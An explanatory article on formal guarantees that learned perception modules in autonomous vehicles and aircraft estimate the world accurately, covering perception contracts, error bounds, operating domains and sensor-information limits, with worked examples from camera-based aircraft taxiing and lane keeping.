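# Formal guarantees that a learned system's perception matches the world

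## What a guarantee about perception claims

A learned perception system is a program, usually a neural network, that turns sensor readings into estimates of facts about the world, such as the distance to the car ahead or the position of an aircraft on a runway. Engineers fit the program's parameters to example readings until its estimates are right for most of them, but this doesn't establish how the program will behave on other readings. A formal guarantee is a mathematical proof that the estimates stay within a stated distance of the truth under stated conditions. Work on these guarantees draws on statistics, control theory and formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves properties of programs.

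Guarantees about perception are needed because control depends on its results. In a Nautilus account of this research, Luca Carlone of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology pointed out that an autonomous vehicle's control system relies on well-established technology but acts on perception results that nobody has guaranteed. The estimates do not have to be perfect. A driver whose speedometer is never wrong by more than 5 miles per hour can still avoid speeding by keeping the needle 5 below the limit. The difficulty is specifying the roads, weather and speedometers for which that error limit always holds, and showing that it does.

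### From the world to the next action

The state, written s, is the set of facts about the world that the system must know. The environment factors, written e, are everything else that affects a sensor reading, such as light, weather and worn paint. The sensor h maps both to an observation o, for instance an image. The perception module f maps the observation to an estimate ŝ of the state, the controller c picks an action u from the estimate, and the action changes the state according to the dynamics D:

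o = h(s, e),  ŝ = f(o),  u = c(ŝ),  next state = D(s, u).

The difference between ŝ and s is the perception error. The chain forms a loop because the new state produces the next observation, so an error at one moment changes what the sensor observes at the next. *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* (Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2025) describes autonomous cars and aircraft using the same four components: sensor, perception, controller and dynamics.

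Several research groups have worked on one small instance of this loop, an aircraft that taxis by camera. In *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*, Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020) simulated a Cessna 208B Grand Caravan rolling at 5 m/s along runway 04 of Grant County International Airport. A camera on the right wing takes one picture a second. They cropped each picture and shrank it to 8 × 16 grey values by averaging the brightest pixels in each block. A small network uses these 128 values to estimate the crosstrack position p, which is the distance in metres from the centreline, and the heading error θ, which is the angle between the aircraft's nose and the runway direction.

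Katz and colleagues turned the taxiing aircraft into a verification problem in 2021. Cai, Fan and Bak, in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-Based Neural Network Control Systems*, took it over from them with this steering law:

φ = −0.74 p̂ − 0.44 θ̂.

Here φ is the steering angle, and the hats mark estimates, which the controller uses because it has no access to the true p and θ. All angles are in degrees. Chakraborty and Bansal (2022), in *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, use the same two gains and give the heading error in degrees. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) also gives the network's heading output in degrees.

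Arithmetic confirms that the angles are in degrees. For an aircraft 5 m off the line with a heading error of 10 degrees, φ = −3.7 − 4.4 = −8.1, which is an ordinary steering angle in degrees but more than a full turn in radians. Converting only the heading to radians also fails, because the heading term becomes too small to damp the turn back to the line. For small angles and the 5 m wheelbase that Cai and colleagues use, the damping ratio is about 0.87 with degrees throughout, so the aircraft returns smoothly with hardly any overshoot. With mixed units the ratio is about 0.015, and the aircraft would weave across the centreline for minutes.

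Under this law, if the network always reports a position one metre too far to the right, the controller steers until p̂ = 0, and the aircraft settles one metre to the left of the line.

The numbers in this literature don't all come from the same system. Julian and colleagues used a different rudder control law, r = 0.015p + 0.008θ, so their results apply to a different controller. Papers also use the name TaxiNet for both the Stanford network and Boeing's experimental taxiing system, which uses a different network.

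### The strongest claim

The claim that an engineer would most like to have is a worst-case bound. For every state s in a set S and every combination of environment factors e in a set E,

|f(h(s, e)) − s| ≤ r.

S and E together make up the operating domain, the conditions for which the designers claim the guarantee. For the taxiing aircraft, r is a pair of values, one in metres for p and one in degrees for θ. r could also vary with the state, as it does in a perception contract, which states a relation between the true state and the estimate that is enough to keep the whole system safe.

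S is easy to write down. Cai and colleagues take p from −11 to 11 m and θ from −30 to 30 degrees. E is much harder, because "everything else that affects the image" has no natural end. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) treats finding all the relevant factors as a complex problem in itself, and assumes that domain experts prescribe the dominant ones. Fremont, Chiu and colleagues chose such factors when they tested Boeing's system in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020). They varied cloud type, rain and time of day. They had also included a tyre mark on the runway, but dropped it once experiments showed that its effect was negligible. A guarantee over their E would hold for every cloud type on the list but would not cover snow.

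The modeller also chooses which variables belong to the state and which to the environment. Chakraborty and Bansal include the distance travelled along the runway in the state, whereas Cai and colleagues include only p and θ. In the smaller model, distance along the runway becomes another environment factor, so "for every e" has to cover every stretch of the runway.

In a loop, the environment factors take a new value at each step. Cai and colleagues' definition lets e range over all of E separately at every step, so it covers real sequences, such as a cloud passing over, and impossible ones, such as noon followed a second later by dusk. A proof over all of them guarantees more than the aircraft needs, and a proof may fail because of a sequence that no aircraft will meet.

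The worst-case bound can also be false for any useful r. Chakraborty and Bansal found unusually large network errors when the aircraft was near the edge of the runway and pointed away from the centreline, so that little of the runway was in the picture. Making the bound true requires a larger r or a smaller S that excludes such states.

### Three weaker claims

Nobody knows how to write down h for a real camera, and this is why most published results prove something weaker.

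A *probabilistic claim* replaces "for every" with a random draw. If s and e come from some probability distribution, then

|f(h(s, e)) − s| ≤ r with probability at least 1 − α,

where α is a small number that the engineer chooses. The support for it is usually a set of labelled samples together with exchangeability, the assumption that the new case and the samples could have come in any order with equal probability. No single condition has protection under this claim, because the permitted errors may all fall in one place. Fremont and colleagues found that Boeing's network performed about equally well along the whole runway, except between roughly 1,350 and 1,500 m, where a second runway crosses and hides the markings. Imagine a module that is perfect everywhere else and always wrong on those 150 m. With positions spread evenly over the 2,000 m that they sampled, it satisfies the claim at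 α = 0.075, and yet every aircraft that taxis the full length passes through the stretch where it fails.

A probabilistic guarantee also depends on what is treated as random. *SAVER* (2024), a toolbox for probabilistic verification, tests the Cessna from a single starting point, 5 m off the centreline with a 10-degree heading error. After 100 m, the aircraft had to be within 1 m of the centreline with at least 90% probability, and the system did not meet this requirement. The randomness in the test was pixel noise, so a pass would have established a probability only over that noise, from that one starting point, and would not have covered clouds or shadows.

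A *robustness claim* concerns one recorded image, o₀. In the definition that Julian and colleagues use, for every disturbance x that changes each pixel by less than δ,

|f(o₀ + x) − f(o₀)| < ε.

This "for every" covers an enormous set of images. With 256 grey levels per pixel and δ = 0.028 on a scale from 0 to 1, each of the 128 pixels can take about 15 values, which makes about 10¹⁵⁰ images. But the set excludes a kind of change that matters on a runway: a shadow, which changes a few pixels by far more than δ.

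The formula also compares one output with another and does not include the true state. A network that is 3 m wrong on o₀ can still be robust there, in which case it is about 3 m wrong on all 10¹⁵⁰ images. To bound the perception error, one must add the error on the recorded image to the formula's bound, which requires a label for that image, and assume that the disturbance did not change the true state.

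A *sensor-model claim* puts a mathematical or learned model g in the place of the camera. The model takes the state and some extra numbers z, which stand in for the environment factors, and for every s in S and every z in a set Z,

|f(g(s, z)) − s| ≤ r.

Cai and colleagues illustrate the substitution with a car. The phrase "all images with a car 5 m ahead" has no precise mathematical meaning, because the images also depend on the car's appearance, the weather and whatever else is on the road. They replace it with "all images that this particular generator can produce for a distance of 5 m", which defines a precise set that a program can analyze.

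How informative the claim is then depends on what z stands for. In the taxiing model of Cai and colleagues, z is a pair of numbers, each between −0.8 and 0.8, that the generator uses to vary its images. A proof for all such pairs covers every image the generator makes from them, but nobody can translate the pairs into a range of weather. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) raise this objection in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, and train a model in which each number in z is a physical quantity, such as the lighting, with a stated range. "For every z" then means "for every lighting condition between these limits", which an airport operator could compare with the weather outside.

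### Why 99% test accuracy is none of these

Suppose a network estimates the aircraft's position to within half a metre on 9,900 of 10,000 test images (the numbers are invented). This result describes only those 10,000 past images.

The test refutes the worst-case bound with r = 0.5 m because it produced 100 counterexamples. Even a perfect score would not have proved the bound, because the operating domain contains far more conditions than any test set. The score has no bearing on robustness, which concerns the images close to each test image, and it involves no sensor model.

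It comes closest to the probabilistic claim, but it still needs a statistical allowance for chance in which test images were drawn. It also needs a reason to think that the next image comes from the same mixture of conditions, which requires knowledge of the airport and how the test set was put together.

Simulated runs by Fremont and colleagues show how much the mixture of conditions matters. They drew over 4,000 runs at random, with times from 6 am to 6 pm and a fixed procedure for setting clouds and rain, and tested whether the aircraft would get within 1.5 m of the centreline in ten seconds and stay there. It did so in 55.2% of the runs and left the runway entirely in 9.1%. Almost every late-morning run succeeded, but the system failed consistently in the early morning. A team that tested only from ten to noon would have reported a nearly flawless system. When the researchers gave the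 controller the true position and heading in the failing cases, every one succeeded, so the fault lay in perception.

A per-image score also doesn't show how likely errors are over a whole journey. At one image a second, 100 m of taxiing takes 20 images. If each has a 1% chance of a bad estimate, independently of the others, the chance of at least one bad estimate is about 18%. One bad estimate is rarely a disaster, because the next image corrects it. But assuming independence is optimistic, because the aircraft's own shadow, which Fremont and colleagues identified as a cause of failures on clear afternoons, stays in view from one image to the next. Repeated errors in the same direction can steer the aircraft off the runway.

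Julian and colleagues ran their controller through 400 random simulations in four kinds of cloud. It passed them all, and after 20 seconds the aircraft was at most about 1 m from the centreline. They then searched for harmful disturbances of the images and found a sequence that drove the aircraft more than 10 m off the centreline, although no pixel changed by more than 0.028 on a scale from 0 to 1. When they limited the changes to 0.027, the search found no failure. This is also a test result rather than a guarantee, because a harmful sequence could exist that the search missed.

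### The theorem and the assumption

Each of these guarantees has the form "if A, then B", where A describes the sensor, the source of the data or the possible disturbances, and B is the bound on the error. The theorem establishes that B follows from A, and a reader can check the proof line by line or with a program. Whether A is true of a particular camera on a particular aircraft depends on physical conditions such as the glass, paint and weather, so only measurement can provide evidence about it.

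For the sensor-model claim, A is the statement that the model can produce every image the camera will deliver, or one close enough to make no difference. Akinwande and colleagues write that the guarantee holds for the real system to the extent that the model is faithful, and Cai and colleagues concede that safety under the generator does not guarantee safety in the real world. The taxiing studies are another step removed from the real world because their images come from a flight simulator, so even a generator that matched those images perfectly would be a model of a simulated camera.

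More computing power cannot remove the assumption. Mitra and colleagues note that verification tools for neural networks cannot check a relation between the true state and the estimate, because these tools analyze a network's inputs and outputs, and the true state is only implicit in the input image. Someone has to supply the link between states and images, either as a model of how states produce images or as a collection of images with the true state measured for each.

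If the assumption fails, the theorem is still true but no longer applies to the aircraft. This would happen if a maintenance crew repainted the centreline in a colour that the sensor model cannot produce. The change can't be detected from the proof, so anyone who relies on the guarantee needs a separate way to notice it.

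## State how much perception error the system can tolerate

Proving a program correct requires a statement of what it should do, and programmers can write one for most programs. A sorting program, for example, is correct if its output contains the same numbers as its input, in increasing order. Nobody can write such a statement for a network that locates a runway, because it would have to define in pixels what a runway looks like. "A grey strip with a white line along the middle" leaves out runways under snow and includes many roads. Pedestrians are even harder to define, since they carry umbrellas, push bicycles and stand half hidden behind vans. A definition that got every case right would itself be a program that recognises the object, and someone would have to verify that program too.

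It is much easier to specify what the whole system must do than what its perception must do. Hsieh, Li and colleagues point out in *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions* that a lane is difficult to specify by the brightness of pixels, while the requirement that a lane-keeping car stay in its lane is fairly obvious. A perception contract is derived from such a safety requirement. For each true state s, it gives the set M(s) of estimates on which the controller can act safely. The contract relates the state to the estimate without referring to the image, so it doesn't need to define what a lane looks like.

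### Conformance and correctness

Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, define a contract by two obligations. With R for the set of safe states, they are:

- Conformance: f(h(s, e)) is in M(s) for every s in S and every e in E.
- Correctness: if the controller receives any estimate from M(s) at each step, the system never leaves R.

Safety follows by induction. Conformance guarantees that the first estimate is in M(s). Correctness covers every action the controller could take on such an estimate, so the next state is safe, and the same reasoning applies to the next image. S must contain every state that the real system reaches, but a crude S is enough, so the proof doesn't have to assume the bound it establishes. For example, engineers can check conformance over the full width of the runway and then prove that the aircraft stays within 3 m of the centreline.

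Verification tools can prove correctness because it involves only the controller, the dynamics and M, which are formulas and ordinary code. Conformance involves the camera and the weather, and *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems* (Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues, 2023) concludes that engineers can only test it, using images whose true state they know. When researchers report that they have verified a vision-based system in this way, they have proved correctness but only tested conformance, with the result given as a percentage.

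The safety theorem of Astorga and colleagues also assumes that the model of the vehicle's motion allows everything the real vehicle can do. The model can be loose. For instance, it may permit any skid up to a certain size without describing how wet the road is.

### An error budget for the taxiing aircraft

The steering law φ = −0.74 p̂ − 0.44 θ̂ makes it possible to calculate how much constant error the aircraft tolerates. Suppose the network always adds 1 m to the position and 2 degrees to the heading. The aircraft settles where it rolls parallel to the centreline (θ = 0) with its wheel straight (φ = 0):

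0 = −0.74 (p + 1) − 0.44 × 2,  so  p = −(1 + (0.44/0.74) × 2) = −2.19 m.

The heading error accounts for 1.19 m of this, more than the position error does. If the two errors have opposite signs, they partly cancel, and the aircraft settles only 0.19 m from the line. In general, constant errors of up to a metres and b degrees keep the resting position within d metres as long as

a + 0.59 b ≤ d.

This inequality is a small contract for the resting position. Under the 1.5 m limit that Fremont and colleagues used for Boeing's aircraft, the Stanford aircraft could tolerate a position error of at most 0.31 m if its heading error were 2 degrees.

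Real errors change from one image to the next, so the aircraft has no fixed resting position. An error that switches sides in time with the aircraft's swings can push it further each time, by an amount that depends on the damping. For small angles and a start on the centreline, the worst sequence of errors within 1 m and 2 degrees takes this aircraft 2.21 m off the line. That is only slightly further than constant errors take it, because the steering law damps the motion well, with a damping ratio of 0.87. If the ratio were 0.1, the worst sequence would take a vehicle more than six times as far as a constant error of the same size.

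That calculation doesn't cover an aircraft that starts 5 m off the line at a sharp angle, or error limits that differ from place to place. These cases need reachability analysis, which computes a set containing every state the system could enter. A program takes the set of possible starting states, lets the estimate be any value in M(s), computes a set containing all possible next states, and repeats. If none of these sets includes an unsafe state, correctness holds for every sequence of errors the contract permits.

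### A centre from data and a width from the requirement

Hsieh and colleagues built their contracts for a simulated electric car that keeps to its lane using LaneNet, a public neural network that finds lane markings. They divided the car's positions, up to 1.2 m from the middle of the lane, and its headings, up to 15 degrees, into a grid of cells. In each cell i, the permitted estimates form a ball:

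‖ŝ − (Aᵢ s + bᵢ)‖ ≤ rᵢ.

Linear regression on labelled images gives Aᵢ and bᵢ, so the centre follows the network's usual bias in that cell. Over the whole grid, the centre is a piecewise-linear function of the truth. An optimisation program searches for the estimate nearest to the centre that would make the controller break the safety requirement at the next step. The width rᵢ is just below that estimate's distance from the centre, so no estimate inside the ball would make the controller break the requirement at that step. The researchers also replaced the camera and network with M in the controller's C code and verified the result with CBMC, a tool that proves properties of C programs.

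They then measured how often LaneNet's estimates fell inside the balls, using at least 300 test images per cell. That many images give 90% confidence that the true fraction is at most 6.2 percentage points below the measured one. On the finest grid, which had 160 cells, the measured fraction was above 90% in several cells. It was very low in the cells around the middle of the lane, although the car is safest there.

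The low scores in the middle of the grid came from the requirement. Hsieh and colleagues had required that a combined measure of position and heading error never grow from one step to the next, and a car already on the line can satisfy this only with a perfect estimate. When they required only that the measure stay below a fixed limit, these low scores disappeared. Low scores remained at two corners of the grid, where the car really is in danger. A low score can therefore mean that perception is poor or that the requirement is stricter than necessary for safety, and an engineer has to find out which before retraining the network.

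The researchers also warn against reading the percentages as probabilities of safe driving, because they sampled positions, road types and lighting evenly.

A ball allows the same error in every direction, but an error that steers the car back towards the middle does less harm than one that steers it away. Astorga and colleagues therefore write contracts as decision trees, nested if-then conditions on sums and differences of true and estimated values. A learning program builds a tree that allows all the harmless estimates in the data. A solver then searches for an estimate that the tree allows but that would break the requirement. If it finds one, the learning program adds it to the data as a bad example and builds another tree.

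One of the resulting contracts covers a car 0.6 to 1.2 m to the left of the centreline and turned slightly towards it. It requires only that the heading error be below 0.132 radians, about 7.6 degrees, and that the position error in metres and the heading error in radians add up to less than 0.163. There is no lower limit, because an error in the other direction makes the car steer harder towards the centreline.

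With 24,144 simulated images and speeds between 2.5 and 3 m/s, the method found contracts in all 40 regions of the grid. The researchers tested the contracts on images from 800 new simulated drives. The contracts correctly classified estimates as harmless or harmful in 99.9% of cases in regions where every training image had led to a harmless estimate, and in 88.6% of cases in the other regions. The network already breaks its contracts there on some training images, so those contracts describe what a better network would have to achieve.

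Even the proof of correctness has a small gap. Rounding sometimes led the solver to report false counterexamples. When the solver found only these, the researchers accepted the contract, though they acknowledge that they had not strictly proved it in those cases.

### Assumptions derived without any images

A contract fitted to one network must be refitted after retraining. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues avoid this in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* by deriving the contract from the controller and dynamics alone. They compute the weakest assumption, which admits every network the system would be safe with and rules out all others.

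One example is Boeing's taxiing system, which must keep the aircraft within 8 m of the centreline and within 35 degrees of its direction. The model has three positions (left, centre and right) and three headings (left, straight and right). The controller can turn left, turn right or go straight. An algorithm lets the perception estimates take any values and finds all the sequences of estimates that end in a violation. It then builds the assumption about perception by excluding those sequences.

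When the aircraft is more than 2.7 m to the right and points more than 11.66 degrees to the right, three estimates are safe: the true one, "right, pointing right", and two false ones, "right, pointing straight" and "centre, pointing right". The last can be wrong by several metres, and an ordinary accuracy test would count it as a mistake, but it does no harm because the controller turns left in all three cases.

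Păsăreanu and colleagues also derive an assumption that refers only to the estimates, so a monitor on the aircraft can check it without access to the true position and heading. The assumption has seven states, one for each combination of position and heading that the model can reach from a start on the centreline. In effect, the monitor tracks the aircraft using its starting point and the commands it has received. The monitor's guarantee depends on the aircraft moving exactly as the coarse model predicts, so a slipping wheel would undermine it.

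The researchers estimated the network's error rates from 11,108 images to find out how often the monitor would step in. The probability that the network breaks the assumption approaches 1 as the run gets longer, though more slowly for a more accurate network. The monitor keeps the modelled aircraft safe, but it will almost certainly interrupt a long enough run.

### Shrinking the operating domain until a contract holds

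If a network's errors are larger than the system can tolerate, engineers can improve the network, change the controller or claim the guarantee for fewer conditions. Li and colleagues automated the third option. They fit both the centre and the width of the contract to data, so that M(s) covers a chosen fraction of the network's estimates. (Conformal prediction is another way to choose the width.) They then use reachability analysis to check whether the system is safe with this M. If it isn't, their program splits the set of starting positions, removes the environmental conditions under which the estimates are furthest from the truth, fits a new contract and repeats the check.

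They applied the method to a simulated aircraft landing by camera. A network finds known points on the runway in each image, and a geometric calculation turns them into the aircraft's position and orientation. The aircraft has to fly through a series of shrinking rectangles down to the touchdown area. The ambient light varied from 0.2 to 1.2 on the simulator's scale, and the angle of the sun to the runway varied from −0.1 to 0.6 radians.

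After 12 rounds, the program had a contract and a smaller, irregularly shaped domain. It had removed many conditions with ambient light below 0.6 or above 1.15. It had also removed a patch with nearly ideal ambient light, 0.95 to 1.1, where the sun stood at 0.25 to 0.4 radians and its glare hid the runway points from the network. At the same sun angles, dim ambient light of 0.4 to 0.6 was acceptable because the sun made up for it. An engineer who set separate limits for light and sun angle would have missed both effects.

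Li and colleagues tested the domain with simulated landings. All 30 landings inside it met the requirement, and 8 of 10 outside it failed, so the program had removed conditions that were dangerous. But the 30 successes are limited evidence that the domain is safe, since they are compatible with a failure rate of nearly 10%.

The proof assumes that every estimate conforms to the contract, so it can't fill this gap. The researchers aimed for 90% conformance and measured 92.4% on about 40,000 samples. Their formula to allow for chance is valid only if the contract is chosen before the samples, but their algorithm fits the contract to the same samples, which tends to inflate the measured rate. In the 30 landings, which provided fresh data, 98.6% of the estimates conformed. Each landing involved about 1,000 estimates, so about 14 per landing violated the contract, and the proof no longer covers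 a landing after its first violation. One of the 30 aircraft left the set of states that the analysis had computed, although it still landed safely.

The same group has since extended the approach from avoiding unsafe states to stability, meaning that the system returns to its intended path and stays near it. The standard tool for proving stability is a Lyapunov function, which assigns each state a number that is zero at the desired state and falls as the system approaches it. *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses data and models of the controller and dynamics to construct contracts that assure stability. The paper applies these contracts to find operating domains for a visual landing system, using images from simulation and Google Earth. The method works for environments that can be described by a finite list of parameters.

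### From the estimate back to the truth

A contract starts from the true state and gives the permitted estimates. An aircraft in operation has only the estimate, from which it must work out where it could be. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (Sun, Yang and Mitra, 2023) trains a neural network to do this. The network takes an estimate and the vehicle's own state and computes an ellipsoid that should contain the true value. Training penalises ellipsoids that miss the true value and also large ones, since a large enough ellipsoid would always contain the true value but would not usefully narrow down where it is.

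In one experiment, a real quadcopter had to find a landing pad with its camera and switch off its motors inside a box 10 cm wide, 10 cm long and 5 cm high. The perception error arose mainly because the camera was not synchronised with the motion-capture system that tracked the quadcopter. On test data, the ellipsoids did not contain the true value less than 0.2% of the time. A controller that used the ellipsoids landed the quadcopter safely, and one without them failed.

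Sun and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the miss rate, but it includes a term proportional to √(p/N), where p is the number of parameters in the network and N is the number of training samples. With more parameters than samples, this term can easily exceed 1, which makes the limit meaningless. The test result is stronger evidence, but like any such percentage, it depends on how often each true position occurs.

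A preimage, the set of all states for which the contract permits the estimate just received, avoids this dependence. If the contract holds, the true state must be in that set. Suppose a contract for the taxiing aircraft allows a position error of 0.5 m plus a tenth of the distance from the centreline (the numbers are invented). An estimate of 4 m then means the aircraft is between 3.18 and 5 m from the line. The interval extends further above 4 m than below it because the contract allows larger errors further from the line. An estimate of 13 m has no preimage on a runway that extends 11 m to either side, so it proves the network has violated the contract.

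A monitor could raise an alarm whenever the preimage includes an unsafe state. Li and colleagues regard computing preimages as the key difficulty in using contracts this way. The computation is easy for one number and a simple formula, but an aircraft's position and orientation involve several numbers, and many states may fit the same estimate.

### When there is no true value

All these methods require the true state for at least some images. Hsieh and colleagues assume an ideal function that gives the right answer for every state, which geometry determines for a car in its lane. Astorga and colleagues add that a contract can be checked during operation only in places with enough sensors to measure the true state.

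Neither is available for a pedestrian's intention to cross the road. Two people who watch the same recording may disagree about the intention, and the pedestrian may not have decided yet. A network can match the majority opinion of human labellers, but that doesn't guarantee anything about what the pedestrian will do.

Engineers can replace a pedestrian's intention with something measurable, such as whether the pedestrian steps into the road within two seconds, which they can check afterwards on a recording. But the same scene can lead to either outcome, so the system can at best estimate a probability beforehand.

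They can also leave intention out of the state. The perception module then estimates only the pedestrian's position and speed, and the model of motion allows any movement a person could make, much as the model of the car allows for skids. A proof can then cover the uncertainty about intention as part of correctness, but the car has to be very cautious. Someone who stands 1 m from the lane and can move at 2 m/s could be in it half a second later, so the car would have to drive very slowly past every bus stop.

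## Check that the sensor readings determine the state

A perception contract sets how accurate the estimates must be. The sensor may not provide enough information for any network to meet the contract. Engineers can check this before choosing or training a network, because the check depends only on the sensor and the world.

### Two states with the same image

Suppose two states s₁ and s₂ can produce the same observation o, perhaps under different environment factors, so that h(s₁, e₁) = h(s₂, e₂) = o. The perception module has only o to work with, so it computes the same estimate ŝ in both cases. By the triangle inequality,

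|s₁ − s₂| ≤ |s₁ − ŝ| + |ŝ − s₂|.

The terms on the right are the errors in the two cases. They add up to at least the distance between the states, so one of them must be at least half that distance. The proof assumes nothing about f, so it holds for every network, regardless of its size or training. Choosing an estimate at random doesn't help, because the inequality holds for every choice and therefore for the average errors too.

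In an invented example, a runway has two identical markings 60 m apart, and the camera image is the same at both. An estimate halfway between them is 30 m wrong at both, and any other estimate is more than 30 m wrong at one of them. With five such markings in a row, the first and last are 240 m apart, and the unavoidable worst-case error rises to 120 m. A good average test score can hide the problem if few test images come from one of the markings.

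The ambiguity affects only the position along the runway. The same images may still determine the crosstrack position and heading, which are all the steering law uses. Engineers therefore need to check only the quantities that appear in the contract.

Researchers in medical and satellite imaging face the same limit when they reconstruct a picture from incomplete measurements. Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues (2026), in *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems*, define the feasible set of a measurement as all the signals that could have produced it with some permitted noise. By the argument above, half the diameter of the largest feasible set is a lower limit on every estimator's worst error. (When the signals are hidden variables that nobody has labelled, the corresponding question is called identifiability.)

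The feasible set depends on which signals are possible. If the operating domain covers only the stretch of runway around the first marking, the second marking drops out of the set and the ambiguity disappears.

Iagaru and colleagues also give algorithms that estimate the diameters from samples, and prove that the estimates converge to the true values under suitable sampling assumptions. For a runway, this means searching a labelled collection for pairs of images that match to within the noise but come from distant positions. One such pair proves a limit on accuracy, but finding none is weaker evidence because the collection may lack matching images.

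The ambiguity is hard to detect from a network's output, because the network can fill in missing information with a plausible guess. Iagaru and colleagues cite a clinical study of a neural network that speeds up MRI scans. Image quality was good or fair in 94.5% of cases, but 84.8% of the accelerated sequences contained new artefacts, some of which could be mistaken for signs of disease.

### Nearly identical images

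Real sensors add noise. If noise can shift an observation by up to ε, two states whose noise-free observations are no more than 2ε apart can produce the same reading, because the noise can move both observations to the midpoint. The half-distance limit applies to these states too.

Without noise, a network could separate two nearly identical images, but only by reacting strongly to the small difference between them. If both estimates must be within r of the truth, they differ by at least |s₁ − s₂| − 2r, so the network magnifies the difference between the images by a factor of at least

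(|s₁ − s₂| − 2r) / |o₁ − o₂|.

Suppose a hairline crack beside one marking changes the image by 0.01 on some scale, and the contract allows an error of 1 m. The estimate must then move by at least 58 m when the image changes by 0.01. A wet patch or a speck on the lens that resembled the crack could move the estimate just as far.

*The troublesome kernel* (2020) measures this magnification with a local Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of output change to measurement change over all measurement changes up to a chosen size. *Average Kernel Sizes* (2025) describes the resulting trade-off between accuracy and stability. Better training can correct a network that is more sensitive than it needs to be. But when two distant states produce nearly identical measurements, retraining cannot remove the sensitivity without reducing accuracy.

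The magnification can also grow gradually. In an image from a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a car 1.8 m wide appears 1,800/d pixels wide, where d is its distance in metres. The car is 90 pixels wide at 20 m and 18 at 100 m. A one-pixel error in the measured width changes the estimated distance by about 0.2 m at 20 m and by 5 to 6 m at 100 m, because the magnification grows with the square of the distance. A contract that allows the same distance error everywhere may therefore be easy to meet for nearby cars but impossible to meet for distant ones.

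### What a sensor allows a controller to achieve

A task may not require an accurate estimate of the state. *Fundamental Limits for Sensor-Based Robot Control* (Majumdar, Mei and Pacelli, 2022) therefore sets an upper limit on how well any controller can perform the whole task with a given sensor, whatever the controller's design or computing power.

They score the task between 0 and 1. Let q be the best expected score without any sensor, and let I be the mutual information between state and observation, which measures how much an observation reduces the uncertainty about the state. For a single decision, the best expected score p with the sensor satisfies

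p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) ≤ I.

The largest p that satisfies this inequality is the bound. Suppose the aircraft must decide which of two equally likely markings it has reached, so a guess is right with probability q = 0.5. Identifying the marking with certainty takes ln 2 ≈ 0.69 units of information. If the image provides only 0.1 units, no controller can be right more than about 72% of the time. For tasks with several steps, Majumdar and colleagues apply a similar bound repeatedly, working backwards from the last step.

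The first example needs almost no sensing. A robot in a row of five cells must reach a goal without entering a lava cell. The fixed sequence left, right, right reaches the goal from every permitted start and earns an expected reward of 3.425 over five steps. When the sensor reports cells completely at random, the upper bound on expected reward is 3.5, which correctly allows for a high reward even with a useless sensor.

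In the second example, a robot has to follow a falling ball without knowing in advance which way it will move sideways. A controller with a noiseless sensor did better than the upper bound on performance with a sensor that had a typical horizontal position error of 0.5 m, so no software could make up for that much noise.

The third example compares depth sensors on a robot that chooses one of ten preset paths past six randomly placed cylinders. With a sensor that measures distance along 5 rays, no controller can avoid a collision more than 79% of the time (this bound holds with 95% confidence). A neural network with a 50-ray sensor avoided collisions about 86% of the time, which proves that the 50-ray sensor is better for this task. Testing one controller on each sensor could not prove this, because a better controller for the 5-ray sensor might exist. In a similar comparison, a network with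 a sensor range of 1.5 m exceeded the upper bound for a range of 0.9 m.

The bound is only an upper limit on success, and there may be no controller that reaches it. It applies to average success over an assumed distribution of situations, so it can't replace the half-distance limit in a worst-case argument. Computing it requires a finite set of actions and a sensor model that gives the probability density of each observation in each state. Such a model exists for a depth sensor with a few rays, but nobody has one for a camera on a runway.

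*Fundamental Limits for Sensor-Based Control via the Gibbs Variational Principle* (Pacelli and Theodorou, 2026) explains that the bound is also loose when feedback works well, because the information is calculated from how the state would spread out with no feedback. A good controller keeps the state close to where it should be, which leaves the sensor with less uncertainty to remove. The paper's new lower bound on cost takes this into account. A low cost implies a narrow spread, which limits the information, which in turn keeps the cost from falling too far. The new bound is the one cost at which these relations agree. It also allows continuous controls and costs with no upper limit.

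They tested it on a simulated car that follows a figure of eight and measures its position but not its heading. At the lowest noise level, the new lower bound was about 10% of the cost of a standard controller, so the best possible cost could be anywhere between about 10% and 100% of that controller's. The version of the bound that ignores feedback gave a negative number, which is uninformative because the cost cannot be negative. On a simpler problem with a known optimum, the new bound reached over 80% of the optimal cost, but only when the sensor was very noisy.

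### Several readings and known motion

A sequence of readings can determine the state even when a single reading can't. For example, the aircraft may later pass a sign that stands after only one of the two identical markings, which shows which marking it saw. A system is observable if its readings over some period, together with its known commands and dynamics, determine its state.

If the whole runway repeats every 60 m, rolling further doesn't help an aircraft determine its position, because two aircraft 60 m apart receive the same images as long as they move in the same way. But an aircraft that knows where it started and counts its wheel turns can tell the markings apart, provided its distance estimate drifts by less than 30 m between markings.

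For a linear system, a matrix calculation decides the question. Let the state develop as s(t+1) = A s(t) and let the sensor deliver o(t) = C s(t). The first reading is C s(0), the second is CA s(0), the third is CA² s(0), and so on. Stacking these matrices gives the observability matrix

W = [C; CA; CA²; …; CAⁿ⁻¹],

where n is the number of state variables and each semicolon starts a new block of rows. Two starting states produce the same readings exactly when W maps their difference to zero. If W has full column rank, meaning that no column is a combination of the others, only a difference of zero does this, and the readings determine the state. If n readings aren't enough, further readings don't help either. Known commands only add known amounts to the readings, which one can subtract. Mishra, Shoukry and colleagues (2015) use this test in *Secure State Estimation*, along with a stricter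 version for sensors under attack.

Consider a vehicle with position d and constant velocity v, and a sensor that measures only position, once a second:

A = [1 1; 0 1],  C = [1 0],  W = [1 0; 1 1].

The two columns of W are independent, so the system is observable. The velocity is the second reading minus the first. If the sensor measures only velocity, C = [0 1] and W = [0 1; 0 1]. The first column is zero, so the readings are the same for every starting position, and we can't determine where the vehicle is from any number of them.

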